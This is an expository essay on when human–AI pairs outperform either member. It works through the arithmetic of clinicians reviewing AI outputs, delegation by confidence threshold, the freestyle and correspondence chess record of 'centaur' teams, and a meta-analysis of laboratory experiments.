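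Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the machine's errors (c = 50%) and overturns 3% of its correct outputs (f = 3%). If the machine is wrong in 10% of cases, then among 1,000 patients it produces 100 errors and 900 correct outputs. She corrects 50 of the errors and overturns 27 of the correct outputs, so the error rate falls from 10% to 7.7%. If a better machine is wrong in only 2% of cases, she corrects 10 of its 20 errors but overturns about 29 of its 980 correct outputs, so the error rate rises from 2% to 3.94%. Her c and f are the same with both machines, but the better one leaves her fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to overturn.

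Review breaks even when the machine's error rate is f/(c + f), or about 5.7% for this reviewer. With the better machine, she would do net harm even if she caught every error, because she would overturn 29 correct decisions while fixing 20 wrong ones. At her actual catch rate, she would help only if she overturned less than about 1% of its correct outputs.

The calculation assumes that c and f stay the same as the machine improves, and they may not. The errors that are easiest to catch probably disappear first, which would lower c. A reviewer who learns to trust the machine will overturn fewer correct outputs, but she may also stop checking its work.

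Review by clinicians can raise or lower an AI system's error rate. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) collected counts from seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's diagnosis and then decided. In a study of knee scans, a simulated AI was wrong in 19.8% of cases. The radiologists corrected 66% of its errors but overturned 20% of its correct outputs, and the final error rate was 22.7%, slightly better than their own unaided rate but worse than the AI's. Specialists who examined video of growths in the bowel corrected a smaller share of a real AI's errors, 42%, but they overturned only 5.5% of its correct outputs, and the error rate fell from 27.1% to 19.8%.

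False alarms can be common even among experts. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI ratings of teaching videos, experts disagreed with 44% of the errors that researchers had planted and with 10% of the correct ratings. Even if every disagreement led to a reversal, reviewers like these would help only if the machine were wrong in more than about 18.5% of cases.

Noticing an error also doesn't guarantee that it gets corrected. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) tested AI models as reviewers of an AI model's answers. Self-review caught the most errors but brought no significant gain in accuracy. It also rejected 35% of the correct answers, and only 15% of its rejections led to a repair, compared with 43% for a reviewer from a different family of models. The false rejections did little damage because in 15 of 18 cases the model gave the same correct answer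 again. A doctor who can overrule the machine outright lacks this safeguard when she wrongly rejects a correct answer.

### Weighing errors by harm

In the error rate, an unneeded antibiotic and an untreated case of sepsis each count as one error. Review reduces total harm only if ec times the average harm of the errors the reviewer corrects is greater than (1 − e)f times the average harm of the errors she introduces.

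This can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that the machine with the 2% error rate errs only by missing cases of sepsis, that the reviewer's only new errors are unneeded antibiotics, and that a missed case does ten units of harm and an unneeded antibiotic does one. In 1,000 patients, the machine alone misses 20 cases, which is 200 units of harm. With the reviewer, there are 10 missed cases and about 29 unneeded antibiotics, which is about 129 units. Review nearly doubles the number of errors but cuts the harm by about a third. On these figures, review is worth having if a missed case is at least three times as bad as an unneeded antibiotic.

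Review can also reduce errors while increasing harm. Suppose the errors of the machine with the 10% error rate are all false alarms, and the reviewer, tired of alarms, dismisses 27 real cases of sepsis while she cancels 50 false ones. Errors fall from 100 to 77, but if a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed case as 10, harm rises from 100 units to 320. The error counts don't determine these weights, so someone has to decide how many unneeded courses of antibiotics are as bad as one missed case.

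Review also takes time. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule that accounts for the delay. Review is worthwhile if the chance that the machine is wrong exceeds the chance that the output will still be wrong after review, plus the harm from the delay divided by the harm from an error. Suppose 4% of reviewed orders are still wrong, and the delay does one-hundredth as much harm as a wrong order. Then only orders with more than a 5% chance of being wrong should go to a doctor. If a wrong order does a tenth as much harm and the delay is just as harmful as before, the cut-off rises to 14%, so errors of different severity need different cut-offs.

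### The ceiling for a pair

In a centaur, the human and the machine can each reach an answer before the pair settles on one. At best, a pair that chooses between these two answers will be wrong only when both members are wrong.

Suppose the machine is right 90% of the time and the doctor 80%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 10% of 20% of cases, which is 2%, so together they can be right at most 98% of the time. That is well above what either achieves alone, which explains much of the centaur model's appeal.

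Shared errors lower the ceiling. A blurred scan or a missing allergy note can mislead both the doctor and the machine. If the doctor is also wrong on half of the machine's errors, both are wrong in 5% of cases and the ceiling is 95%. If she is wrong on all of them, the ceiling is 90% and she adds nothing to the machine. In the bowel study, the specialist and the AI were both initially wrong in 13% of decisions, about twice the 6.3% that independent errors would have produced. That put the ceiling at 87% instead of nearly 94%. People can exceed the ceiling by reconsidering, however, and the specialists reached the right diagnosis in 18% of the cases that both had initially got wrong.

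Real pairs are also far from perfect at choosing between their two answers. Suppose a machine is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, a doctor is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 26% of cases, with the machine right in 18% and the doctor right in 8%. If they toss a coin whenever they disagree, the pair is right 85% of the time, which is worse than the machine alone. To beat the machine, the pair has to choose correctly in more than 18 of every 26 disagreements.

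*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) measured how much the judgments of people and early image-recognition programs overlapped on 4,800 distorted photographs. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the judgments of a person and a program correlated at about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two programs. Because its members' judgments differed more, a mixed pair could outperform two people or two programs even if one member was somewhat weaker. The advantage disappeared if one member was much less accurate than the other, and the more their errors overlapped, the smaller that gap had to be. A statistical model combined the answers, so these results don't show that a person could have combined them equally well.

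On some tasks the overlap is much greater. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5. The errors correlated at 0.96 for future events and 0.22 for the results of social science experiments. Instructing the model to reason against the expected answer reduced the correlation for future events to 0.50. Byun and Wilder also proved that overlap matters more to someone who isn't sure how good the machine is. If the errors are not positively correlated and the machine is at least somewhat informative, that person can use its advice in a way guaranteed to help on average. If the errors are positively correlated, the guaranteed gain shrinks and may vanish.

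### What a pair needs to beat both members

Complementarity, in which a person and a machine together do better than either alone, is sometimes mathematically impossible. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, sort cases into types and assume that the pair's average error on each type lies between the errors of its two members. Under this assumption, the pair cannot beat both members if one is at least as good as the other on every type. Nor can it if the person gives the machine's advice the same weight on every type, as a doctor would by always averaging the machine's estimate with their own.

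In one example, doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. They are off by 0.75 of a grade on average, and an algorithm is off by 0.5. On half of the patients, the doctors are off by 1.15 and the algorithm by only 0.2. On the other half, the doctors are off by 0.35 and the algorithm by 0.8. If a doctor combines the two judgments and gives three-quarters of the weight to whichever is more accurate on each half, the result is off by 0.45 on average, which is better than either alone. In another version, the two differ less and the doctor gives more weight to the less accurate one. The combined result is then off by 0.79, which is worse than either alone.

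Even the successful pair makes some patients worse off. The average error for patients whom the doctors graded well rises from 0.35 to 0.46. Donahue and colleagues proved that a pair which beats both its members cannot improve on the unaided doctor for every type of patient. If it did, the algorithm would have to be better than the doctor on every type, and the hospital would do best to use the algorithm alone.

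*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that trying to avoid such mistakes by following the more confident member of a pair can backfire, even if both members are calibrated. Calibration means, for example, that 90% of the patients a member gives a 90% chance of sepsis have it. An invented ward of 350 patients illustrates the problem.

| Patients | Doctor's estimate of sepsis | Machine's estimate of sepsis | Truth |
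|---|---|---|---|
| 270 | 90% | 90% | Sepsis |
| 30 | 90% | 40% | No sepsis |
| 30 | 40% | 90% | No sepsis |
| 20 | 40% | 40% | Sepsis |

Both members are perfectly calibrated, and each makes 50 mistakes alone. The pair makes 80 if it follows the more confident member or averages the two estimates. Of the patients to whom a member gives a 90% chance of sepsis, 90% have it, but none do when the other member disagrees. A hospital with records of both sets of estimates could discover that a disagreement always means no sepsis, and use this to cut the mistakes to 20.

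The theorem covers any fixed rule that turns such estimates into a yes-or-no answer. A rule that is guaranteed never to do worse than the less accurate member must in effect always follow the same member, unless the other is completely certain. Pairs can still succeed, but a guarantee requires more than calibration. It also requires independent errors or data on how the members' errors are related. The theorem still allows an arrangement in which one member decides and the other overrules only obvious mistakes. A reviewer who worked this way would also keep f close to zero.

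Suppose a doctor and a machine work as a pair and keep every answer on which they agree. Campagner and colleagues proved that the pair is more accurate than either member alone if the doctor is right in more than half of the disagreements where the pair sides with the doctor, and the machine is right in more than half of those where the pair sides with the machine. If the machine is more accurate than the doctor, only the first condition needs checking, and it is another form of the review inequality.

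Doctors may fail this test partly because they count the same evidence twice. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 50% chance of sepsis, and a blood test triples the odds to three to one, or 75%. If she then consults a program that has seen only the same test, its advice adds no new evidence. If she treats it as separate evidence anyway, she triples the odds again to nine to one, or 90%. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) modelled this habit in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. In their model, when the doctor and the program share a moderate amount of information, a weak program makes her decisions worse and a stronger one improves them. When they share a great deal, assistance is never the best option. If programs keep improving and people don't learn to use them better, the program alone eventually outperforms the assisted doctor, however much information they share.

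### Delegation by case

Delegation by case avoids some of these problems because the doctor doesn't have to combine her judgment with the machine's on every patient. In the simplest version, the machine attaches a confidence score to each output. Outputs that score above a threshold go out without review, and a person handles the rest. To set the threshold, developers run the machine on cases with known answers, count the errors above each possible threshold, and choose the one that automates the most cases within the error rate they will accept.

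A threshold can look safe by luck, especially if developers have tried many. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, guard against this with a statistical test. In a pilot, experts check the answers that a system would have released, and a threshold passes only if errors are rare enough to rule out luck at a chosen confidence level. On questions about financial reports, with a 5% limit on errors, the share of tasks the system could handle alone rose from 2.5% to about 24% as the experts checked more answers. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Cho and Sun also proved that raising the threshold does not always reduce errors when a system may revise its answer until it passes, because a different threshold can lead it to release a different answer.

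Such a test requires experts to check many more answers when errors can kill, because the acceptable error rate is lower. To show with 95% confidence that a single threshold keeps the error rate below 5%, experts must check 59 released answers and find no mistakes. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, they must check nearly 3,000 and find none.

A confidence threshold doesn't account for how good the doctor is. If the machine has a 90% chance of being right and the doctor 99%, the case should go to her, but if the machine has only a 70% chance and she has 60%, the machine should keep it. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows how a system can learn when to defer from samples of an expert's past decisions. The method trains a classifier, which makes the prediction, and a "rejector", which decides whether to hand the case over. During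 training, the system is penalized for handing over a case that the expert would have got wrong. What it learns therefore depends on the experts in its data, and a hospital whose doctors have different strengths might need to retrain it.

Showing people an AI's estimate may add little once the AI can delegate cases to them. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) compare the AI's accuracy at each level of confidence with the accuracy of people who have seen its estimate, and automate the cases where the AI is more accurate. In their fact-checking experiment, the best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the uncertain ones along with its estimate. Leaving out the estimate made almost no difference. When they recalculated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the best policy still sent some cases to people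 but was barely more accurate than full automation. The participants were not professional fact-checkers, so experts might have added more.

In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) propose that AI act alone on some cases and advise on others. A case can go to the AI only, the clinician only, or both. They criticize earlier schemes for relying mainly on the AI's confidence and on whether its result was normal. Their rule also considers the type of task, the patient's history, how serious the decision is, and the known weaknesses of both the AI and the clinicians.

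They illustrate the proposal with software that reads biopsies of the large bowel, of which roughly 30–40% are normal. If the software classifies a sample as normal with high confidence and the doctor who examined the bowel with a camera also saw nothing wrong, the report goes out without a pathologist's review. If the camera examination found something abnormal, a pathologist reviews the sample whatever the software's confidence. She also reviews every abnormal result, with the help of the software's classification. When the software's confidence is low, she reads the sample herself and may consult its output. Samples from transplant patients can go straight to her, because these patients may have a rare complication that the software wasn't trained to recognize.

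Jia and colleagues report no trial of this design, although in a retrospective analysis of breast screening a simpler rule detected more cancers than unaided radiologists, with fewer false alarms. They also point out drawbacks. The software would take the quickest cases, so removing a third of the samples would save much less than a third of the pathologists' time. Trainees would see fewer normal samples and might start to find disease where there is none. However, clinicians would no longer risk taking the blame for every AI error they failed to catch, though staff who audit the automatic reports might face that risk instead.

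### Confident errors on unfamiliar cases

Delegation by case is weakest against errors that the machine makes with high confidence. Nobody reviews those outputs, so c is zero for such errors. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks tend to be overconfident and that their scores may not reflect real conditions. Confidence can also be least informative when the choice between human and machine matters most. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied a quiz competition that paired expert players with AI agents and found that the models' reported confidence was close to chance when the humans and the AI disagreed.

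Unfamiliar cases are the most likely source of trouble. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a hospital's patients has a bowel disease that was absent from the software's training data, and the software classifies all of their samples as normal with 99% confidence. A stricter confidence threshold won't catch them, because their scores are as high as healthy patients' scores. Cho and Sun's guarantee wouldn't help either if the disease was absent from the pilot, because it holds only if future cases resemble the ones the experts checked.

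The camera examination in Jia and colleagues' design is a better safeguard because it doesn't depend on the software's score. If the camera reveals the disease in nine out of ten patients, only one in ten of these samples goes out unreviewed. But a disease that leaves the bowel looking normal could get past both checks. The hospital could also send a random 5% of the automatic reports to a pathologist. If the disease was present in 1 in 1,000 of those reports, she would see, on average, one case of it for every 20,000 automatic reports, and the software would have missed 19 others.

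## What centaur chess tournaments showed

Algebra can show when a human and a machine should do better together than apart. Some of the earliest evidence of whether real pairs do comes from chess tournaments in which players could openly use computers. The best-known result is a victory by two amateurs in 2005.

### Advanced and freestyle chess

In 1997 Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. A year later he introduced advanced chess, in which each player consults a chess program, called an engine, but chooses the moves. He and Veselin Topalov played the first match in León, Spain, both using the engine Fritz 5, and drew 3–3. Because both sides were centaurs, the score couldn't show whether a centaur plays better than an engine alone.

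Freestyle chess made that comparison possible because humans and computers could enter in any combination. The German company ChessBase hosted eight freestyle tournaments on its internet server between 2005 and 2008, and the company behind the chess supercomputer Hydra sponsored them. Some grandmasters entered with a computer, some groups of friends entered with several, and some people let an engine play on its own.

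Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire, won the first tournament under the name ZackS. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), they were rated 1685 and 1398 and beat teams whose grandmasters were rated about 1,000 points higher. By the usual rating formula, an unaided player facing such a gap scores about one point in 300 games. The amateurs had three ordinary computers and four engines. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that they scored 6.5 out of 8 in the main round, while a 16-processor Hydra playing alone scored 3.5. A 32-processor Hydra with some human help scored 4, but its developers had installed it only two days before the tournament and had not fully tested it.

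Stephen and Cramton (2005) report in *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* that they usually considered three or fewer candidates for each move, drawn from their own experience or from agreement among the engines. They divided up the analysis, and when one of them found a promising line, they compared how different engines rated it. They had prepared their openings thoroughly and knew which kinds of position each engine misjudged. In the decisive game of the final, they used an opening that Stephen had tried in hundreds of games on the server. Later in that game, they rejected the move that almost every engine ranked first, because another move would force their opponent's queen out of position.

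In a 2010 essay excerpted in Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition*, Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a better process had beaten a strong machine alone and, more remarkably, a strong player with a machine and a worse process. He used "process" to mean the amateurs' skill at making their computers look deeply into a position.

### Whether a centaur won every tournament

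Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, write that centaurs consistently took first place in the eight tournaments. The second winner, Zor_champ, is the doubtful case because it used Hydra, and a Hydra machine had played under the same name in 2005 with no human involvement. By 2006 a person was taking part. ChessBase's *Before the 3rd PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament on June 16-18* identifies him as the Hydra project's sponsor and reports that he played as a centaur without relying completely on the machine. Part of that account is an assumption, and how often he overruled Hydra is unclear, but the account supports counting all eight winners as centaurs.

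Engines playing alone still did well at times, as the first six tournaments show.

| Tournament | Winner | Engines playing alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1st, 2005 | ZackS, two amateurs | One reached the last eight and lost there |
| 2nd, spring 2006 | Zor_champ, with Hydra | One won the preliminary round, and another came third in the final |
| 3rd, summer 2006 | Rajlich, a team with a grandmaster | About 30 entered, and none reached the final |
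| 4th, autumn 2006 | Xakru, two strong correspondence players | One finished a single win short of a tie for first |
| 5th, March 2007 | Flying Saucers, a club player | Two qualified, but both switched to centaur play for the final |
| 6th, June 2007 | Rajlich | One won the preliminary round and came sixth in the final |

Ibermax, a team of unrated players under Anson Williams, won the seventh tournament, and Ultima, led by the Italian player Eros Riccio, won the eighth.

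The best centaurs probably had an edge over engines playing alone, because luck is an unlikely explanation for eight wins in a row. Dagh Nielsen, the player behind Flying Saucers, estimated that engines playing alone made up 30–50% of the preliminary field in the fourth tournament. If that share was typical and engines were as good as centaurs, the chance of centaurs winning all eight would be between about 0.4% and 6%. But the edge may not have come from human judgment during the games.

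### Where the edge came from

A fair test would give two entrants the same engine, hardware and opening preparation and let a person intervene for only one. The tournaments never did this. The second final probably came closest. Nickel reports in *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* that the engine Rybka came second with its programmer's help and third without it. However, the programmer's team also included a grandmaster and another master, and the two entrants had prepared separately.

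The players' hardware also varied. Nielsen came second in the fourth tournament with a powerful computer that Rybka's author had lent him, and *The Freestyle Champion is Xakru, dammit!* (Nickel, 2006) quotes him doubting that he would have had much chance in the final without it. Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who played in the tournaments and reported on them, called the centaurs' dominance in that final "clear, but lucky", because an engine playing alone would have tied for first if it had won its last game instead of losing it.

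The line between a centaur and an engine was also hard to draw. Nickel (2007) reports in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* that one entrant finished half a point behind the winner after playing only two of his nine games as a centaur. Even an engine that played alone usually relied on a person to choose its hardware and its opening book, a file of prepared moves.

The time limit also affected the results. In the second tournament, each player had 45 minutes plus 5 seconds per move, and four of the eight finalists were engines playing alone. The organizers then raised the limit to 60 minutes plus 15 seconds per move, partly to give humans a more constructive role. ChessBase found only centaurs in the final of the third tournament. The entrants and engines had changed too, so the extra time may not explain the whole difference.

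Kasparov's claim about process is hard to test with a single victory. First and second place were half a point apart in each of the fourth, fifth and sixth finals. In a nine-game final where 60% of games are drawn, luck typically moves an average player's total by about one point. Stephen called his team's first two rounds in the main event very lucky. By July 2007, ZackS had played 65 rated freestyle games and ranked 33rd on a list of 118. The top entry was an engine that had played alone, though its rating came from only 15 games.

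Williams's record is better evidence that skill with engines matters. The Chess Drum's *Anson Williams… King of Freestyle Chess* quotes a ChessBase report that credits him with 23 wins and one loss in 51 games against strong computer-assisted opponents. Neither he nor his teammates had chess ratings.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2022) compared many players' results in ordinary chess tournaments with their results as centaurs and found no correspondence, according to Shoresh and Loewenstein's summary. Krakowski and colleagues concluded that centaurs need different skills from chess players, and suggested that these include data analysis and configuring the machine. But everyone they studied played chess. Differences in chess strength may matter little among chess players even if someone who knew nothing about the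 game would fail as a centaur. The study therefore doesn't justify replacing a hospital's doctors with people who are only good with software.

Individual games show more directly what a human could add. Engines of that time calculated a limited number of moves ahead and could miss anything further away. In the sixth final, a centaur led a 32-processor engine into a sharp opening and launched an attack that depended on a sacrifice six moves later. According to Nickel, the sacrifice was still too far ahead for the engine to see when the attack began. Two moves later the engine spent 11 minutes on its reply, and it soon resigned.

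Humans also added errors. In *Rajlich Team won the third Freestyle tournament* (Nickel, 2006), one finalist turned an equal position into a lost one with a mouse slip, and did it again three rounds later. Others ran short of time while arguing over the engines' suggestions. Champions knew when to step in, and Nielsen explains in *Freestyle Chess* (Nickel, 2007) that a good centaur has to know which positions an engine tends to misjudge. He preferred one familiar engine to several.

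Later research has done little to separate these causes. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning*, reviewed 84 chess studies published since 2023 and found only seven that measured whether humans and AI complement each other. They also warn that a person who plays better with an engine's help may still not play better than the engine alone, which makes augmentation much easier to show than complementarity.

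### A simulated centaur

Shoresh and Loewenstein avoided the problem of unequal teams by building a centaur out of software. Maia, an engine trained only on human games and designed to play like a person, took the part of the human, here a strong amateur. Its partner was Leela, an engine that had learned by playing against itself. Neither engine searched ahead. The team played any move they agreed on, and when they disagreed, a third program, the manager, chose between their two moves.

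The team played 1,000 games against a weak setting of another engine, Stockfish, playing each of 500 opening positions once as White and once as Black. A win counted as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0.

| Who chose the moves | Average score |
|---|---|
| Maia alone | 0.3995 |
| Leela alone | 0.3515 |
| The team, with a strong engine as manager | 0.501 at best |
| The team, with a trained manager | 0.5435 |
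| The team, with an oracle as manager | 0.799 |

Choosing at random between the two moves gave a score between those of Maia and Leela, so the gain came from choosing well and not just from mixing two styles of play.

The strong engine was a surprisingly poor manager. At its strongest setting, it would have scored 0.942 playing alone against the same opponent, yet making it stronger barely improved the team. Shoresh and Loewenstein attribute this to a "curse of knowledge", in which the engine rated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, even though Maia and Leela would have to follow it up.

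The trained manager did better with less information, since it was given the position but not the two suggested moves. To train it, Shoresh and Loewenstein took positions where Maia and Leela disagreed, played out both moves and recorded the results. From these results, the manager learned which partner to choose in which kind of position. It also learned to give more weight to pieces under attack, although nobody had taught it the rules of chess. Shoresh and Loewenstein found no simple guide that a human could use instead. A simpler model they trained on familiar features, such as the number of pieces left and the freedom of the king, chose the same partner every time.

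The oracle could simulate how the game would continue against the actual opponent, which no real player can do. Its score roughly indicates the best score the pair could achieve. The trained manager achieved about 36% of the oracle's gain over Maia alone.

Shoresh and Loewenstein then paired Maia with three increasingly strong versions of Leela, and strengthened the opponent to match. Both the trained manager and the strong engine still improved on Leela alone with the first version, but neither did with the other two. The oracle still made considerable gains while choosing Maia's moves only sparingly. Maia had a few very valuable moves to contribute, but the realistic managers couldn't identify them.

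The simulation involved no real people. Maia matches human moves only a little over half the time, and its partner could not discuss or explain a move. Each trained manager also suited only one pair and one opponent. Still, the experiment offers a plausible reason why human centaurs might lose their edge as engines improve. A doctor who is much less accurate than a program may likewise be right about a few patients whom the program gets badly wrong, but the hospital would struggle to identify them.

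### How the edge shrank

In 2017 an engine called Zor won the Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes, and the best centaur came third. One tournament is weak evidence for either engines or centaurs. That year Kasparov was still confident that a centaur with the right operator could outperform the top machines.

Correspondence chess players have days to choose each move, and the main federation, the ICCF, lets them use engines. In *Talking modern correspondence chess* (Nastasio, 2018), the American player Wolff Morrow says that copying an engine's moves could earn a fairly decent rating but would not take a player to the top. He forced his engine to examine moves that neither he nor the engine had initially considered, and he still used a computer from 2008. But he saw draws becoming more common, and expected that within 25 years a cautious player with a good engine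 and database would effectively play perfect chess.

Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world correspondence championship, describes a faster change in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023). The winner of the fifth championship finished with 12 more wins than losses, while Edwards finished with two more, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. He used to beat opponents by finding moves beyond their engines' horizon, but engines based on neural networks have made this much harder. In one game of his final, he spent 37 moves manoeuvring to make his opponent advance a single pawn. He believed he could force the next advance too, but it would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have allowed his opponent to claim a draw. He tried another plan, but the game still ended in a draw.

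Wins may since have almost disappeared at the top level. A commenter in *ELO rating*, a Lichess forum discussion, counted 126 draws and no wins in the 33rd championship, and 13 draws and no wins so far in the 34th. This is only a forum user's count, but it fits Edwards's remark that strong events now regularly end without a win. The same commenter counted 136 draws and one win in a 2024 candidates' event. According to the commenter, the loser had played a move outside the engine's top five suggestions, so the loser seems to have wrongly overruled the engine.

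Draws alone don't show that the human adds nothing. Every player in these events can use an engine, so if two players improve on their engines by the same amount, their contributions cancel out. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most players believe, any two sides that avoid serious mistakes will also draw, with or without human help. Draws can even become more common when humans have a larger role. When the freestyle organizers gave humans more time in 2006, draws in the final rose from 54% to 75%, although Nickel also blamed cautious play in a short tournament.

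A better test would enter unassisted engines in the same events and compare their results with the centaurs'. One participant in the Lichess discussion proposed running an engine for three minutes a move and predicted that it would draw every game, but knew nobody willing to make the effort. Engine testers get around the draws by starting games from positions that already favour one side, and centaurs and engines could do the same. So far, the evidence shows that a human's help rarely changes the result at the top level, but not whether it ever improves the moves.

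### From the chessboard to the clinic

The idea spread outside chess even as the centaurs' advantage shrank. In 2016 Robert Work, the US Deputy Defense Secretary, spoke of "centaur warfighting". In 2018, a year after Zor's victory, the writer James Bridle still claimed that an average player with an average computer could beat the most sophisticated supercomputer. Medical researchers have applied the name to work on organ transplants. Edwards draws the opposite lesson from chess and expects doctors, lawyers and accountants to face similar pressure within a decade.

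Both forecasts depend on the assumption that other work resembles chess. Hospital work differs from chess in several ways, some of which make a human partner more useful and some less.

The rules of chess are fixed, so an engine can play against itself as often as its makers like, and everything it learns still applies in the next game. A sepsis program can't generate real patients to practise on, and the bacteria, drugs and blood tests all change. This probably slows the machine's progress and keeps the doctor useful for longer. It also means her knowledge of the program's weak points can go out of date, especially when its makers update it.

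Both partners in a centaur chess team see the whole board, so the human can contribute only better analysis, which faster engines can take over. A doctor can notice that a patient looks grey, or hear from the patient's daughter about an allergy missing from the record. More computing power cannot make up for facts that the program never receives. This is the strongest reason to think that centaurs could remain useful for longer in medicine than in chess, though it weakens as hospitals feed more of what doctors see and hear into their software.

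Clinical decisions often lack the clear result that a chess game has. A patient may recover despite the wrong antibiotic or die despite the right one, which makes it harder to tell whether the doctor or the program was right, and so to learn when to trust each. The simulated manager learned from the outcomes of games that it could replay with either move, whereas a doctor never finds out what would have happened to the same patient on the other drug.

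Feedback is also much slower in medicine than in chess. Stephen had played more than 10,000 engine games on the server before the 2005 tournament. A doctor who treated one case of sepsis every day would need 27 years to see that many, and might never learn how some of the cases ended. If skill at working with a machine comes from practice, doctors will acquire it more slowly than chess players did.

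The kind of decision also matters. Shoresh and Loewenstein point out that for a single decision, with no later moves to consider, a subject expert is the best possible manager. Diagnosing one scan is close to this case. Treating sepsis over several days is more like a game because each choice affects the next. A senior specialist overseeing that treatment might approve a plan that would work only if she carried it out herself.

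Finally, tournaments draw attention to the best of a hundred or more entrants, all of them volunteers with at least an hour to spend on one game. The July 2007 freestyle ratings ranged from 2122 to 2754, and many of the lower entrants would probably have done better by letting a good engine play alone. A hospital needs to know how its ordinary doctors perform with the software on a busy shift, which it can't learn from the success of a few champions.

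## Laboratory experiments on people deciding with AI

Freestyle chess players chose their own partners, engines and hardware, so the tournaments couldn't isolate what the human added. Laboratory experiments can come closer by giving people a task, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, and comparing the scores of people alone, the AI alone, and people working with the AI. The participants also resemble ordinary users more than tournament champions do.

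### The average result of 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 such experiments from papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. The search found 5,126 papers, and 74 met the criteria, which included reporting all three scores. Many experiments tested several versions of a system or scored it in several ways, so there were 370 comparisons.

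Some experiments measured accuracy and others measured the quality of a text. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two average scores in standard deviations:

g = J × (average score of the pair − average score of the baseline) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much scores vary from person to person. J is a correction slightly below 1, needed because small samples tend to exaggerate differences. With 20 people in each group, it is about 0.98. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

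People with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If people working alone got 70% of cases right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.64 would mean that people with AI got about 76% right. If the standard deviation were only 2 points, the same g would mean a gain of just 1.3 points, so converting g into lives saved requires knowing more about the task.

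That result is augmentation. Complementarity also requires the pair to beat the AI working alone. People usually gained from having the AI, but on average pairs did worse than whichever member was better alone (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07).

Compared with the AI alone, pairs had a g of 0.30, with a confidence interval that just includes zero, so the average loss doesn't mean that the AI alone usually beat the pair. The human was the better member in 121 of the 370 comparisons, so dropping the human from those would have been a mistake. A hospital can avoid the average loss only if it knows which member is better at the task, so it has to test both.

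The results also varied widely. The pair beat both the human alone and the AI alone in 140 (44%) of 315 comparisons that measured accuracy on decision tasks. Chance explains only about 2% of the variation across all 370 comparisons. Publication bias may have inflated the 0.64, because small studies tended to report larger gains over humans alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign of this bias in the −0.23, and they argue that any bias would probably have favoured studies in which the pair did well.

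### Hotel reviews and birds

The strongest predictor of a pair's success was whether the human or the AI was better alone. Pairs outperformed both members when the human was better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). People still gained more from the AI in the second case, because a better AI can help more, but not enough to match its performance alone.

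To illustrate this, Vaccaro and colleagues use an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, which kept the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy the same across several tasks. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake in one task and classified pictures of birds in another. The last three rows of the table are an illustrative calculation, which assumes that the human's and the AI's errors are independent, and that a pair is always right when both members are right and always wrong when both are wrong.

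| | Hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 55% | 81% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| Human with AI | 69% | 90% |
| Cases in which exactly one member is right | 48% | 36% |
| Share of those cases that the pair gets right | 60% | 86% |
| Share it would get right by always following the better member | 69% | 61% |

On the bird task, people seem to have been good at judging when to trust the AI's answer over their own. On the hotel reviews, they scored 14 points higher with the AI than alone, but would have done better by accepting all its answers. Alone, they scored 55%, barely better than chance on a yes-or-no question, so their reasons for overruling the AI were probably not much better than guesses.

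Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. This is plausible, but their analysis did not measure that judgment directly. If it is true, it poses a problem for safety, because people tend to want a human check most when they hand a decision to a very capable machine, and these are the cases in which the human is least likely to know when to overrule it.

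The type of task mattered too. On decision tasks, where people chose among options or gave a number, pairs did worse than their better member alone (g = −0.27). On creation tasks, such as writing a text, they did better (g = 0.19), although with only 34 comparisons this could easily be chance. Vaccaro and colleagues think creation tasks suit pairs because a person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI. Most high-consequence decisions in medicine and war are closer to the decision tasks.

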